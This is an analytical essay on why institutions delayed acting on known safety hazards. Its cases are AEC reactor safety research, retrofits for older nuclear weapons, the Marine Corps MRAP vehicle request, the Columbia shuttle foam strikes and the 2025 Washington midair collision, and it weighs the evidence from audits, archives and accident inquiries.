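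In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's control to a separate division, and Shaw left the agency. Idaho National Laboratory reports that funding for safety research improved at once and work on LOFT sped up. Congress then split the AEC, and from 1975 the NRC had its own safety research programme, so a regulator could commission a study without asking the people in charge of building reactors. Kerr also described notable improvements in research, which he attributed partly to reorganisation and partly to new money.

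The effect of the separation is hard to measure, because two years of damaging publicity had already strengthened the case for more research. LOFT still took another five years to reach its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test. But the separation did remove a direct conflict of interest, since after 1973 no single manager had to choose between breeder development and safety research on existing plants.

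LOFT had completed 43 tests by the end of 1982, and the large-break tests indicated that the AEC's method for calculating such accidents was conservative. This gives some support to officials who had believed that the plants had adequate margins, but it does not show that they were right to wait so long to find out. The same result in 1971 might have spared the industry some restrictions and a bitter hearing. A bad result would have been far more useful before dozens of large plants were under construction.

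### Safety devices for older nuclear weapons

The AEC also built the country's nuclear weapons, with the armed services as its customers. In an accident, a stray electrical signal might set off a nuclear explosion, or a fire or crash might detonate the ordinary explosive inside the weapon and scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several steps towards detonation as it fell. Parker Jones was a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. He concluded in a 1969 memorandum that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memorandum under the Freedom of Information Act while writing *Command and Control* (2013), his history of nuclear weapon accidents.

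In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a numerical safety standard for new weapons. It required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. By 1972 Sandia's engineers had developed a set of devices to meet it. These shield the parts that could fire the weapon against stray electricity, and are meant to leave the weapon harmless if a fire destroys the devices themselves. The first weapons with these devices entered service in 1977, but thousands of older ones did not have them.

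Sandia's managers could not order a retrofit, just as the AEC's regulators could not order a reactor test. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the AEC that older weapons carried by aircraft might not be safe enough in an accident, and urged it to modify or retire them. Bob Peurifoy, another senior Sandia engineer, made the same argument for years. According to Schlosser, the Pentagon preferred to spend its money on new weapons.

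The services had some good reasons to hesitate. A retrofit cost money and took weapons out of service, and new weapons with the devices were due to replace many of the old ones. If a bomb will be retired in two years, the small reduction in risk may not justify the cost of modifying it. This argument is weaker if retirement is repeatedly delayed, because the bomb may stay in service for another decade. Officials could also cite the fact that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion as evidence that the danger was low, but the Goldsboro accident had shown how much luck might have been involved.

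Insensitive explosive is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, but adopting it was a harder choice because it provides less energy for its weight. A warhead that uses it is heavier, so a missile must carry fewer warheads or fly less far. The Navy chose a more sensitive explosive for the W88, a new warhead for its Trident II missile, for reasons of performance as well as money.

A panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee in December 1990 that only a little over half of the stockpile had modern electrical safety devices and about a quarter had insensitive explosive. The panel attributed the slow adoption of the explosive to past decisions that gave priority to technical and operational requirements. It had access to classified information and did not depend on the armed services for its conclusions, so its report is stronger evidence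 than a participant's recollection. But the report explains the choice of explosive better than the delay in fitting electrical devices to particular older bombs.

The delay ended because of public pressure and the end of the Cold War. In 1990 the heads of the weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns, and the press reported them. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed a short-range nuclear missile from bombers on alert because of doubts about its safety. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert, and the government later retired many of the older weapons. The services had been right that retirement would eventually solve much of the problem, but the retirements came more than 15 years after Fowler's warning.

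### What the private papers added

Much of the cooling dispute was public at the time. Congress published testimony on the research budget, and in 1971 it printed the advisory committee's complaint about funding and GAO published its audit of LOFT. The archives mainly add what officials believed and why they acted.

The archives show that William Ergen, the chairman of the 1967 task force, and a minority of its members thought many of the draft's conclusions were judgements, not solid facts. The minority considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions. The AEC's staff then drafted several press releases, some with a detailed summary, and the commissioners chose the least informative. In June 1971 Price told reporters that the interim criteria would protect the core. Seaborg's private explanation was that the AEC had an immediate problem with "the attitudes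 of licensing boards". The public heard only Price's statement. The two statements are compatible, since officials can believe a rule is adequate and still issue it early for political reasons.

Seaborg left a 25-volume journal. The NRC history also draws on his office files, those of Commissioner James Ramey, and the records of Shaw's division, the advisory committee and the congressional committee. *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports that the NRC has scanned and published Okrent's manuscript of nearly 1,100 pages on reactor safety. Manufacturers appear mainly through their letters, other people's notes of meetings and the trade press, so their private reasoning is harder to recover. Even with the AEC's files, the NRC history could not establish how strongly the regulatory staff objected to Shaw's budget decisions.

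The record on weapons is more one-sided. The government has released some of the memoranda Sandia's engineers wrote, and several of the engineers gave Schlosser long interviews. William Stevens, who led Sandia's nuclear safety department, wrote an internal history of the laboratory's safety work. Historians have seen much less of what the Air Force and Navy wrote to one another about the cost of retrofits, partly because much of it remains secret. The available account therefore comes mostly from the people who gave the warnings, and the services' case for waiting may have been stronger or weaker than it now appears.

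## What an audit found about the Marine Corps request for mine-resistant vehicles

When every office involved has to answer auditors' questions, an audit can give a fuller picture of a delay than the one-sided papers on nuclear weapon safety do. In 2008 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined a request that Marines in Iraq had made in 2005 for vehicles that could survive bombs buried in the road. The auditors interviewed 68 people, including the former head of the Marine Corps and the general who had signed the request. They established in detail how the request lapsed, but people still disagree about why it did and how many deaths the delay caused.

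### Why the shape of the hull matters

Marines in western Iraq relied heavily on the Humvee, the American forces' standard light truck. A bomb that explodes under a truck can kill the people inside by throwing fragments into the cabin, by sending a wave of pressure through the air, or by hurling the vehicle upwards so violently that the floor and seats injure the crew. A V-shaped hull deflects much of the blast sideways, so less of its force pushes the vehicle up than with a flat floor. Extra height puts the crew further from the explosion, and extra weight reduces how far the same push moves the vehicle. The Humvee was flat-bottomed, low and light, with an aluminium body.

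Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, combine a V-shaped hull with heavy armour. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed such vehicles by the 1970s, and the US military knew about them. A 1994 report on the American operation in Somalia called the Humvee a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with the protective kit engineers had made for it. The kit could withstand less than 12 pounds of explosive, and about two-thirds of anti-vehicle mines contained more than that. Armour on a Humvee's doors and sides helps against roadside bombs, which accounted for most attacks in early 2005, but does little against a blast from below.

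### How the request lapsed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February 2005 | A commander in western Iraq makes an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. |
| 29 March 2005 | Officers brief the Marine Corps safety board, and its chairman favours mine-resistant vehicles. |
| June 2005 | The Commandant, who heads the Corps, decides to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model, the M1114. |
| August 2005 | The Corps stops processing the request for MRAPs. |
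| May and July 2006 | The command in western Iraq requests 185 MRAPs and then another 1,000, this time through a channel that serves all the armed services. |
| November 2006 | The first contracts follow. |
| 2 May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchase. |
| November 2008 | The total shipped to the war zones reaches 12,073. |

In 2005 an urgent request from Marines went to the Combat Development Command at Quantico, Virginia. A working group there had to propose a way to meet the need, called a course of action. The Marine Corps Requirements Oversight Council would then decide whether to validate the requirement. If it did, one office would find the money, the command would write a detailed statement of what to buy, and a separate office would buy it.

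The working group never wrote the course of action, so the council never ruled on the need and nobody sought funding. At the end of March, the group sent an information paper to Lieutenant General James Mattis, who ran the command. The group's members gave the auditors three versions and could not remember which one they had sent. The version with the latest date recommended buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately. Mattis said he had told his staff to keep working on a solution and did not know why no course of action followed.

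The council had little reason to suspect a problem. The working group's chairman briefed it three times, and at the last briefing, on 8 August, he reported no difficulties and said that the purchasing office was developing a solution. The office had found nine possible manufacturers and drafted a plan, but it was waiting for the council to approve the requirement. Each body could therefore believe that the other had to act next. When no approval came, the purchasing office gave up.

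The Assistant Commandant, the Corps' second-in-command, chaired both the council and the safety board. At the safety board's meeting in March, he had told Mattis to study whether the Corps could develop or buy a mine-resistant replacement for the Humvee. The command could not show the auditors any evidence that it had done the study.

Poor records made it easier to lose the request. After 22 March 2005, nobody updated its file in the command's tracking system until an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006. Some of the command's staff believed that the Marine headquarters for the Pacific, which had forwarded the request, had later downgraded it to non-urgent. Officers at that headquarters had no record of this and doubted that they had the authority to do it. *Government Audit*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, summarises a 2007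 Navy audit which found that the Corps could not say where many of its urgent requests were. For the 29 requests in that audit, the Corps took about six months on average to identify and validate a solution, so the MRAP request was lost at about the time when an ordinary request would have received an answer.

The auditors also criticised the command for not suggesting the joint channel, which opened on 15 July 2005. The command replied that only the regional military commanders could use the channel and that it had not existed when the request arrived. The auditors accepted the point about timing and changed their wording. But the channel had been open for three weeks by the last council briefing, and the command could have told the officers in Iraq to try it.

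### Money for Humvees and money for MRAPs

Nobody had set aside money for MRAPs, so they would have needed reprogrammed funds or supplementary money from Congress, as urgent requests usually did. Armoured Humvees already had funding. Congress provided $216.8 million for them in May 2005, and the following month the Corps estimated that it needed 1,809 for about $415 million, or roughly $230,000 each. MRAPs cost between $500,000 and $1 million each, so 1,169 of them would have cost between $585 million and $1.17 billion.

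The Corps had moved much faster on smaller orders. In December 2003, Marines asked for 27 engineer vehicles of the same mine-resistant type. The council validated the need the next month, and the first vehicle reached Iraq in October 2004. The Iraq Freedom Fund paid for 15, and reprogrammed money paid for the other 12. In April 2005, while the large request was pending, the same fund paid for another 122 mine-resistant vehicles, including 38 for the Marines.

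These orders make it hard to argue that the Corps doubted whether V-shaped hulls worked. The request for 1,169 vehicles differed mainly in size. It needed far more money and factory space, and it would have made a heavy truck part of the everyday equipment of a force that prides itself on travelling light. Any of these could have caused the delay, and the comparison does not show which did.

### Why officials stopped work on it

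The auditors concluded that officials at the command stopped work on the request because they treated the armoured Humvee as the answer to the bombs. General Michael Hagee, the Commandant at the time, told the auditors he had not meant to rule out MRAPs or halt the request. They found no evidence of criminal negligence.

The auditors inferred their explanation from the order of events, because nobody recorded a decision to stop, and they introduced it with the word "apparently". It is still plausible. The general who announced Hagee's decision by e-mail wrote that "we are still operating in a HMMWV [Humvee] world", and junior officials could reasonably have taken this to mean the matter was closed. But the Marine commander for the Pacific replied to everyone on the e-mail, including Mattis, that the Corps needed more than armoured Humvees. The command's leadership therefore knew that a senior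 officer disagreed.

Franz Gayl, a retired Marine officer and civilian science adviser at Corps headquarters, made a more serious charge in January 2008. In *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study*, he argued that officials saw MRAPs as a threat because they would compete for limited funds with existing programmes and planned vehicles, including the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the Humvee's intended successor, which was still years from service. Judging by its papers, Gayl wrote, the working group was more concerned about funding and reprogramming than about the need itself. He also wrote that the official who presented the request had proposed to meet it through the Corps' existing vehicle programmes.

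Gayl had advised the command in western Iraq in 2006 and knew how badly it wanted the vehicles. But his superiors did not let him interview anyone in the offices he was criticising, so his account of their motives rests on documents and other people's recollections. He was also in conflict with the Corps, which gave both sides a reason to present the facts selectively. CBS News' *Did Armored Vehicle Delay Cost U.S. Lives?* reports that he had sought whistle-blower protection in 2007, and that a Marine spokesman called the study his personal opinion. POGO's *Internal Study*, which made his work public, reports that he had twice suffered retaliation for his disclosures.

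The auditors interviewed members of the working group, whose account only partly supports Gayl. They said they had discussed cost, but also whether such heavy vehicles suited the Corps, how to maintain them, and whether they were reliable. Several Marines told the auditors that MRAP-type vehicles already in Iraq sometimes broke down and could not be used. The draft recommendation to buy some MRAPs at once is also hard to reconcile with a group determined to protect competing vehicles. The auditors did not report that anyone had stopped the request to save another vehicle, but they had set out to judge whether the Corps responded properly and on time, so they may not have looked for such a motive.

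Gayl's study also contains evidence of a motive other than money. Planners at Quantico wanted vehicles that aircraft could carry and that would fit on the Corps' supply ships, and MRAPs were too large and heavy. This resembles Halperin's idea that an agency protects what it sees as its essential mission. Officials who believed in a light, mobile force would have preferred the lighter vehicles even if MRAPs had cost their budget nothing.

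A briefing from 2007 appears to support Gayl's charge about money. *Urgent Needs Needed Urgently*, a post on the military blog DefenseTech, reproduces a page headed "MNF-W needs competed against funded programs". MNF-W was the command in western Iraq. According to the briefing, Marines there had made more than 130 urgent requests, of which less than 10% had succeeded. The briefing dates from the time and states the conflict plainly, but it covers the requests as a whole, not specifically the one for mine-resistant vehicles, and it comes from the side that made them. Gayl may also have written it himself. POGO describes a leaked presentation from that year that never reached the senior defence officials it was meant for, and Gayl's study lists a presentation by the holder of his own post that the Corps cancelled in March 2007. If these are the same document, the briefing and the study come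 from the same person, and the briefing doesn't independently support his charge.

Others thought the Corps had made a reasonable choice. *MRAP Sheet* (2008), a post on Military.com, objects that the auditors judged the Corps on very narrow grounds. It points out that hundreds of urgent requests were arriving under a new procedure, and that other commanders thought armoured Humvees balanced protection and mobility better.

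Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, who had signed the request, also defended the Corps. He told the auditors that the armoured Humvee had met the threat at the time, and that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. The auditors did not accept this account, because the request gave the vehicles the highest priority and called the need immediate. According to CBS News' *Probe Blames Marines For Faulty Vehicles*, he had written that the Marines could not continue to take "serious and grave casualties" when a solution was on the market. What he wrote in 2005 is better evidence of what he wanted then than what he recalled after the matter had become a scandal. Even if he had expected the vehicles to take two to five years, the Corps should have kept working on the request.

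### Whether manufacturers could have built them

The Corps' main defence was that nobody could have built 1,169 MRAPs in 2005, and its reply, which the auditors printed in an appendix, gives some good evidence for this. In May 2005 the Corps ordered the 122 vehicles from Force Protection, and delivery took 13 months. At that rate, 1,169 vehicles would have taken more than ten years. In January 2007 the Corps signed contracts with nine manufacturers to raise production, and four of them delivered late or failed to meet the requirements. Armoured Humvees were already in production, and the first of the new ones reached Marines in September 2005.

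The auditors agreed that no manufacturer was ready, but said industry would have expanded sooner if the Corps had approved and funded the request, since companies don't build factories for orders they may never receive. A representative of the purchasing office said the office had done nothing between 2005 and 2006 to build up production, except at Force Protection. By February 2008, contractors were making nearly 1,000 MRAPs a month.

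Limited capacity therefore justified buying armoured Humvees first, but it didn't justify ceasing to process the request, because the Corps could have reduced the shortage by placing orders. In November 2004 the purchasing office drafted a plan to begin delivering MRAPs by March 2006. That date may have been optimistic, given how many manufacturers later had trouble, but the plan shows that officials had considered the problem and thought they could solve it.

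### What the Defense Secretary's order changed

The second attempt went better. The 2006 requests went through the joint channel, the Marine council reviewed them in August, and the first contracts followed in November. The danger was also clearer by then, because insurgents had responded to the armoured Humvees by planting more bombs under the road, and attacks from below increased in summer 2006. Defense Industry Daily's *General Dynamics MRAPs* reports that the stated need grew from 185 vehicles in May 2006 to 4,060 in November. In March 2007 the new Commandant, General James Conway, named MRAPs his top unfunded priority.

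Gates's order in May 2007 made MRAP vehicles the top priority, so other programme offices could no longer easily protect their funds by calling their own work more urgent. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*, he asked Congress to move money from other programmes and used Cold War laws to make steel producers serve MRAP manufacturers first. The priority also encouraged contractors to spend their own money on steel and other parts before orders arrived, according to DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions*, which reprints a GAO account. Contractors had produced 16,204 vehicles by July 2009.

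The first contracts came six months before Gates's order, so he did not start the programme, but he probably made it much larger and faster. Intervention from the top is limited as a general remedy, because a defence secretary can put only a few purchases ahead of all the others. Most of the 130 or so requests from western Iraq never got that kind of attention. Speed also brought risk, because the Pentagon ordered MRAPs while it was still testing them. Gates accepted the risk of waste too, saying, "I don't care what we have left over at the end." The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion.

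In July 2008 the Corps began requiring the command to send every urgent request to the council for a decision, a rule that would have addressed what went wrong in 2005. The council could still refuse a request, but the working group could no longer let one lapse.

### Whether the delay cost lives

Gayl claimed that MRAPs could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries if the Corps had started buying them in large numbers in 2005. The auditors made no such estimate, but they wrote that a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than one in an armoured Humvee. The only evidence they cited was experience in the war zone. *Morbid Math* reports a similar difference, with casualty rates of 6% for troops in MRAPs and 22% for those in armoured Humvees.

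The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan reached a very different result in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011). They studied monthly deaths in several hundred Army battalions as the Army replaced light vehicles with better-protected ones. The Pentagon made them hide the vehicles' identities behind the labels Types 1, 2 and 3, but in their earlier slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles in Iraq* (2010), they called them light, medium and heavy. The medium type appears to be the armoured Humvee, and a magazine article, *The MRAP*, quotes the economists naming the MRAP as a heavy vehicle.

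In simplified form, their equation for the deaths in a battalion in one month is:

*deaths = a × (medium vehicles) + b × (heavy vehicles) + c × (all vehicles of the three types) + other factors*

Because the equation holds the total number of vehicles fixed, *a* is the change in deaths when a medium vehicle replaces a light one, and *b* is the change when a heavy vehicle replaces a light one. The difference, *b* − *a*, is the effect of replacing an armoured Humvee with an MRAP. The other factors include the battalion, the province and the month, which help separate the vehicles' effect from changes in the fighting.

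Over three years, a heavy vehicle cost about $780,000 to buy, ship and run, compared with $345,000 for a medium one. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones therefore cost about $1.2 million a month. Rohlfs and Sullivan valued a life at $7.5 million, so the change would have to prevent about 0.16 deaths a month to be worth its cost, and it fell far short of that. Depending on the version of the equation, replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones in infantry battalions prevented between 0.04 and 0.43 deaths a month, while replacing them with heavy ones prevented between 0.05 and 0.31. On these figures, the armoured Humvees that Hagee chose in 2005 may well have been worth their cost for infantry, but MRAPs provided almost no additional protection.

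The casualty rates appear to cover people inside a vehicle that comes under attack, while the economists counted all deaths in a battalion, including those of soldiers on foot. If bombs hit ten vehicles in a month, each carrying four people, the rates above imply that about nine people would be hurt or killed in armoured Humvees and two or three in MRAPs, a difference of more than six. If bombs hit only one vehicle, the difference would be less than one person, although the MRAP protects its crew just as well.

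MRAPs did arrive in a quieter period. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) dates the economists' data from May 2004 to March 2010. Army casualties in Iraq peaked in June 2007, and the heavy vehicles began to arrive that autumn. The average medium vehicle belonged to a battalion that suffered casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 for the average heavy one. Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly adjusted for this difference by multiplying the effect of the heavy vehicles by four. With that adjustment, each life MRAPs saved in infantry battalions cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within their limit. The adjustment assumes that better vehicles reduce the number of deaths on days with casualties but not the number of such days.

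In *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013), Gayl objected that the study did not account for how soldiers had died, whether their deaths were related to vehicles, or when troops had asked for MRAPs. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that counting deaths per attack, as he preferred, ignores how the vehicles affect when, where and how attacks happen. If insurgents stop bombing MRAPs and shoot at foot patrols instead, deaths per attack on a vehicle may fall while the battalion loses as many people as before. Only Rohlfs and Sullivan's measure can detect this, but their data also include deaths unrelated to vehicles, which make a real benefit harder to find.

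The economists had a stronger objection to the Pentagon's own count of lives saved. According to *The MRAP*, they said officials had counted every soldier in an attacked MRAP as a life saved, which would be right only if all those soldiers would have died in an armoured Humvee. At a casualty rate of 22%, most would have escaped without injury.

None of this answers Gayl's question directly, because he asked about Marines in 2006 and the economists studied Army battalions that mostly received MRAPs in 2008. Their adjusted figures for infantry imply that replacing armoured Humvees with 100 MRAPs would have prevented between 0.3 and 0.9 deaths a month in heavier fighting. If the same held for Marines, having all 1,169 vehicles in service a year earlier would have saved roughly 40 to 120 lives. Injuries greatly outnumbered deaths, so Gayl's "hundreds of deaths and injuries" is possible. But the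 estimates are so imprecise that the true number of lives saved could be close to zero. Manufacturers would also have needed many months to deliver the whole fleet, and insurgents already had a type of bomb that could pierce an MRAP's armour.

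## What accident inquiries found about Columbia and the 2025 Washington air collision

While auditors check whether officials followed their procedures, as they did with the Marines' request, accident inquiries work back from an accident to the people who accepted the risk. Two American inquiries found that, in each case, officials had known about the hazard for years. One examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003, and the other a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

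### Foam strikes as a maintenance matter

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the damage and destroyed the wing.

NASA already had a safety requirement that the tank not shed debris that could harm the shuttle. But foam fell on the first flight, in 1981, and technicians then had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures.

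After each flight, technicians repaired the dents. Managers gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem that took time to repair between flights but did not threaten the crew. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* describes this as a willingness to tolerate events that the shuttle was not designed to experience. Because managers classed the strikes as maintenance, NASA never had to repeal its requirement.

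In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank and hit one of the booster rockets. If managers had classed this as an in-flight anomaly, NASA would have had to resolve it before flying again. Instead, the managers asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, with a deadline that was later moved to after Columbia's planned landing.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked up NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after the October strike and called them "lousy" in an e-mail. The e-mail is good evidence of her opinion of those reasons, but it does not explain why she did not seek the pictures.

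Many people at NASA doubted that such light foam could break a wing panel. In July 2003 the board had engineers fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel at about 775 feet per second, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA had never tested a panel against foam of that size in 22 years of flying. Unlike the agency in the earlier model, NASA had not refused a cheap test. People saw little reason to propose one once foam had become a maintenance matter.

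### The shuttle's budget and the date for Node 2

The Columbia board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), a Space.com news report, lists politics, budgets, schedule pressure and complacent managers among the causes.

NASA's budget rose from $14.31 billion in 1993 to $14.87 billion in 2002, but after inflation it lost about 13% of its value. The shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. In 2000 the agency proposed spending about $2 billion on shuttle safety upgrades over five years, but it soon cut the plan back. It cancelled the largest upgrade, an electric power unit to replace one that burned toxic fuel, after technical problems and a steep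 rise in cost.

The shuttle's expected replacement date moved from 2006 to 2012, then to 2015, and finally to 2020 or later. Officials still cited its coming retirement as a reason not to spend much on it, as happened with the older nuclear weapons. That argument is reasonable for an old vehicle that is about to retire, but the shuttle's retirement was repeatedly postponed.

The cuts don't explain the foam decisions well. The largest upgrades were to engines, power units and cockpit displays, none of which would have kept foam on the tank. The budget may have contributed indirectly, by leaving fewer people and less money to investigate problems that seemed minor.

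The space station's schedule is easier to connect with the foam. After the station's overruns, the White House and Congress put NASA on a kind of probation, and the agency promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the station, on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. By late 2002 the schedule had almost no slack, and meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months. Grounding the shuttle to investigate the October foam strike would probably have made the date impossible to meet.

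The board concluded that schedule pressure may have begun to influence decisions, including the one about that foam strike. It inferred this from timing and incentives, so the conclusion is rightly tentative. NASA could also argue that a firm date is an ordinary way to control a late and expensive project. The schedule cannot explain how managers first came to accept foam strikes, since they had been flying with them for two decades before anyone set a date for Node 2.

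### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of another shuttle, Challenger, in 1986. Rubber seals in its booster rockets were supposed to hold in hot gas. On earlier flights the gas had eroded some of the seals, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied each case, decided that enough margin remained, and judged the next case from there. The evening before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned against flying in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

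In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules before the Challenger accident, and that years of small, documented decisions to accept risk had made the danger look normal. The usual explanation had been that managers knowingly gambled to protect the schedule. The Columbia board adopted Vaughan's explanation. She testified before the board and helped with a chapter of its report that compares the two accidents and argues that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted eroded seals.

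The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Engineers recognised the danger the night before Challenger's launch, and people with authority over them decided to go ahead. If Vaughan is right, an institution can postpone action on a hazard for years without anyone choosing production over safety, and replacing the managers will not help much. Perrow's view implies that engineers need the authority to stop a launch. Columbia partly supports both views, because the long acceptance of foam loss looks like Vaughan's process, while the failure to get pictures depended on who could approve the request.

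### A helicopter route under a runway approach

On the night of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 was turning to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a published route that passed beneath the approach. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The controller relied on the helicopter's crew to see and avoid the airliner. The instructor pilot twice reported that he had it in sight, but the investigators concluded that he had never positively identified it.

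Investigators of the Washington collision established details that no witness knew. They compared the tower's transmissions with the helicopter's cockpit recording and found that the helicopter crew never heard the word "circling", which would have told them that the airliner was changing runways. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

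The inquiry into the Washington collision ruled out a staff shortage as the reason one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that the tower was below its target staffing but had enough people that night to separate the two jobs, which the supervisor had chosen not to do.

The NTSB can legally compel witnesses and documents, which makes it easier to investigate a powerful institution. Senators had more difficulty getting documents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz, Cantwell Announce Agreement on ROTOR Act Ahead of Committee Markup* says the Army repeatedly refused to hand over a 2024 memorandum about flying with position broadcasts switched off. But even the NTSB cannot obtain records that an agency never made or kept. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which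 regulates civil aviation, was required to review its helicopter routes every year but could not show the NTSB that it had reviewed the ones around Washington.

The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB described a "gradual normalization" of visual separation, which resembles what Vaughan described and what the experiments on near misses found. It also found production pressure, as visual separation kept traffic moving at an airport whose arrival rate investigators called unsustainable.

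Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts, which required no new equipment on either aircraft. The change was so quick that the earlier inaction is hard to defend on grounds of cost, although moving helicopters elsewhere did require work on new routes.

### What a traffic receiver would have shown

Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position, height and speed about once a second through a system called ADS-B Out. A receiver called ADS-B In lets pilots see that traffic on a cockpit display or tablet and can warn them aloud. Ground stations can also relay the radar positions of aircraft that are not broadcasting. Flight 5342 did not have ADS-B In. Investigators simulated the alerts that ADS-B In would have produced, as well as those from an application on tablets the helicopter's crew was carrying.

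| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 59 seconds | Simulated alert in the airliner: traffic ahead, low, three miles away and descending |
| 48 seconds | Simulated alert on the helicopter's tablet: traffic ahead, two nautical miles away and 500 feet above |
| 35 seconds | Second simulated alert in the airliner: traffic ahead, low, two miles away |
| About 20 seconds | Actual alert from the airliner's existing collision-avoidance system |
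| About 1 second | The airliner's crew sees the helicopter |

An extra 40 seconds of warning would have been valuable, but it might not have prevented the collision. Airline crews learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and the airliner's pilots were busy turning towards a short runway in the dark. The helicopter had a tablet, but Army pilots did not usually watch it while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive its spoken alerts. A rule that allowed any portable receiver might therefore have changed little in the helicopter's cockpit.

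The NTSB counted the limits of both aircraft's warning systems as a contributing factor. But the investigators found that the helicopter's failure to broadcast over ADS-B made no difference, because radar was tracking it and the airliner could not receive broadcasts. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the bill to require ADS-B, making the stronger claim that 67 lives would have been saved if Army aircraft had used the system both to broadcast and to receive.

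Investigators found a serious fault in the Army's equipment. Eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters, including the one that crashed, had no recent history of broadcasting. The other seven had the wrong time setting and transmitted properly once someone corrected it.

### Why the FAA declined to require it

In October 2007 the FAA proposed requiring ADS-B Out, but said nobody had shown that ADS-B In was necessary for safety or efficiency. The NTSB disagreed in a letter of February 2008, arguing that ADS-B In receivers would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. The letter was a comment on the proposed rule, although politicians and journalists usually date the NTSB's recommendation from it. The NTSB's formal recommendations on receivers in 2021 covered only air tours and certain charter and commuter flights. AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA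 Collision Drops* reports that the 2026 recommendation covers every aircraft wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory.

A 2012 law told the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require ADS-B In receivers at crowded airports by 2020. The agency planned to propose the rule in 2018 and finish it in 2022, after Congress's deadline, but Congress repealed the instruction in 2018. In 2023 and again in 2024, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing ADS-B rules were adequate. After the collision, an FAA official testified that the agency supported requiring receivers wherever aircraft had to broadcast.

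The early refusal is easier to defend than the later ones. An advisory committee completed a standard for the kind of alerting system in the simulation only in 2014, so the FAA could reasonably have waited for the technology to mature. By 2023 that reason no longer applied, and the agency had also seen the NTSB's findings on a 2019 collision between two tour aeroplanes in Alaska. The FAA said it refused because the extra protection was unnecessary, and the NTSB's account contains no evidence that the agency was protecting another programme's funding. The FAA may have been wrong about the risk.

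### The bill and the Pentagon's objections

Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025 with Senator Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Approves Cantwell-Cruz Bipartisan Aviation Safety Bill*, the act would require aircraft operators to install ADS-B In by 2031 and immediately close a loophole for flights that did not broadcast their positions. The loophole came from a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon, which Congress then wrote into law. The FAA could still grant exemptions for sensitive government missions under the bill.

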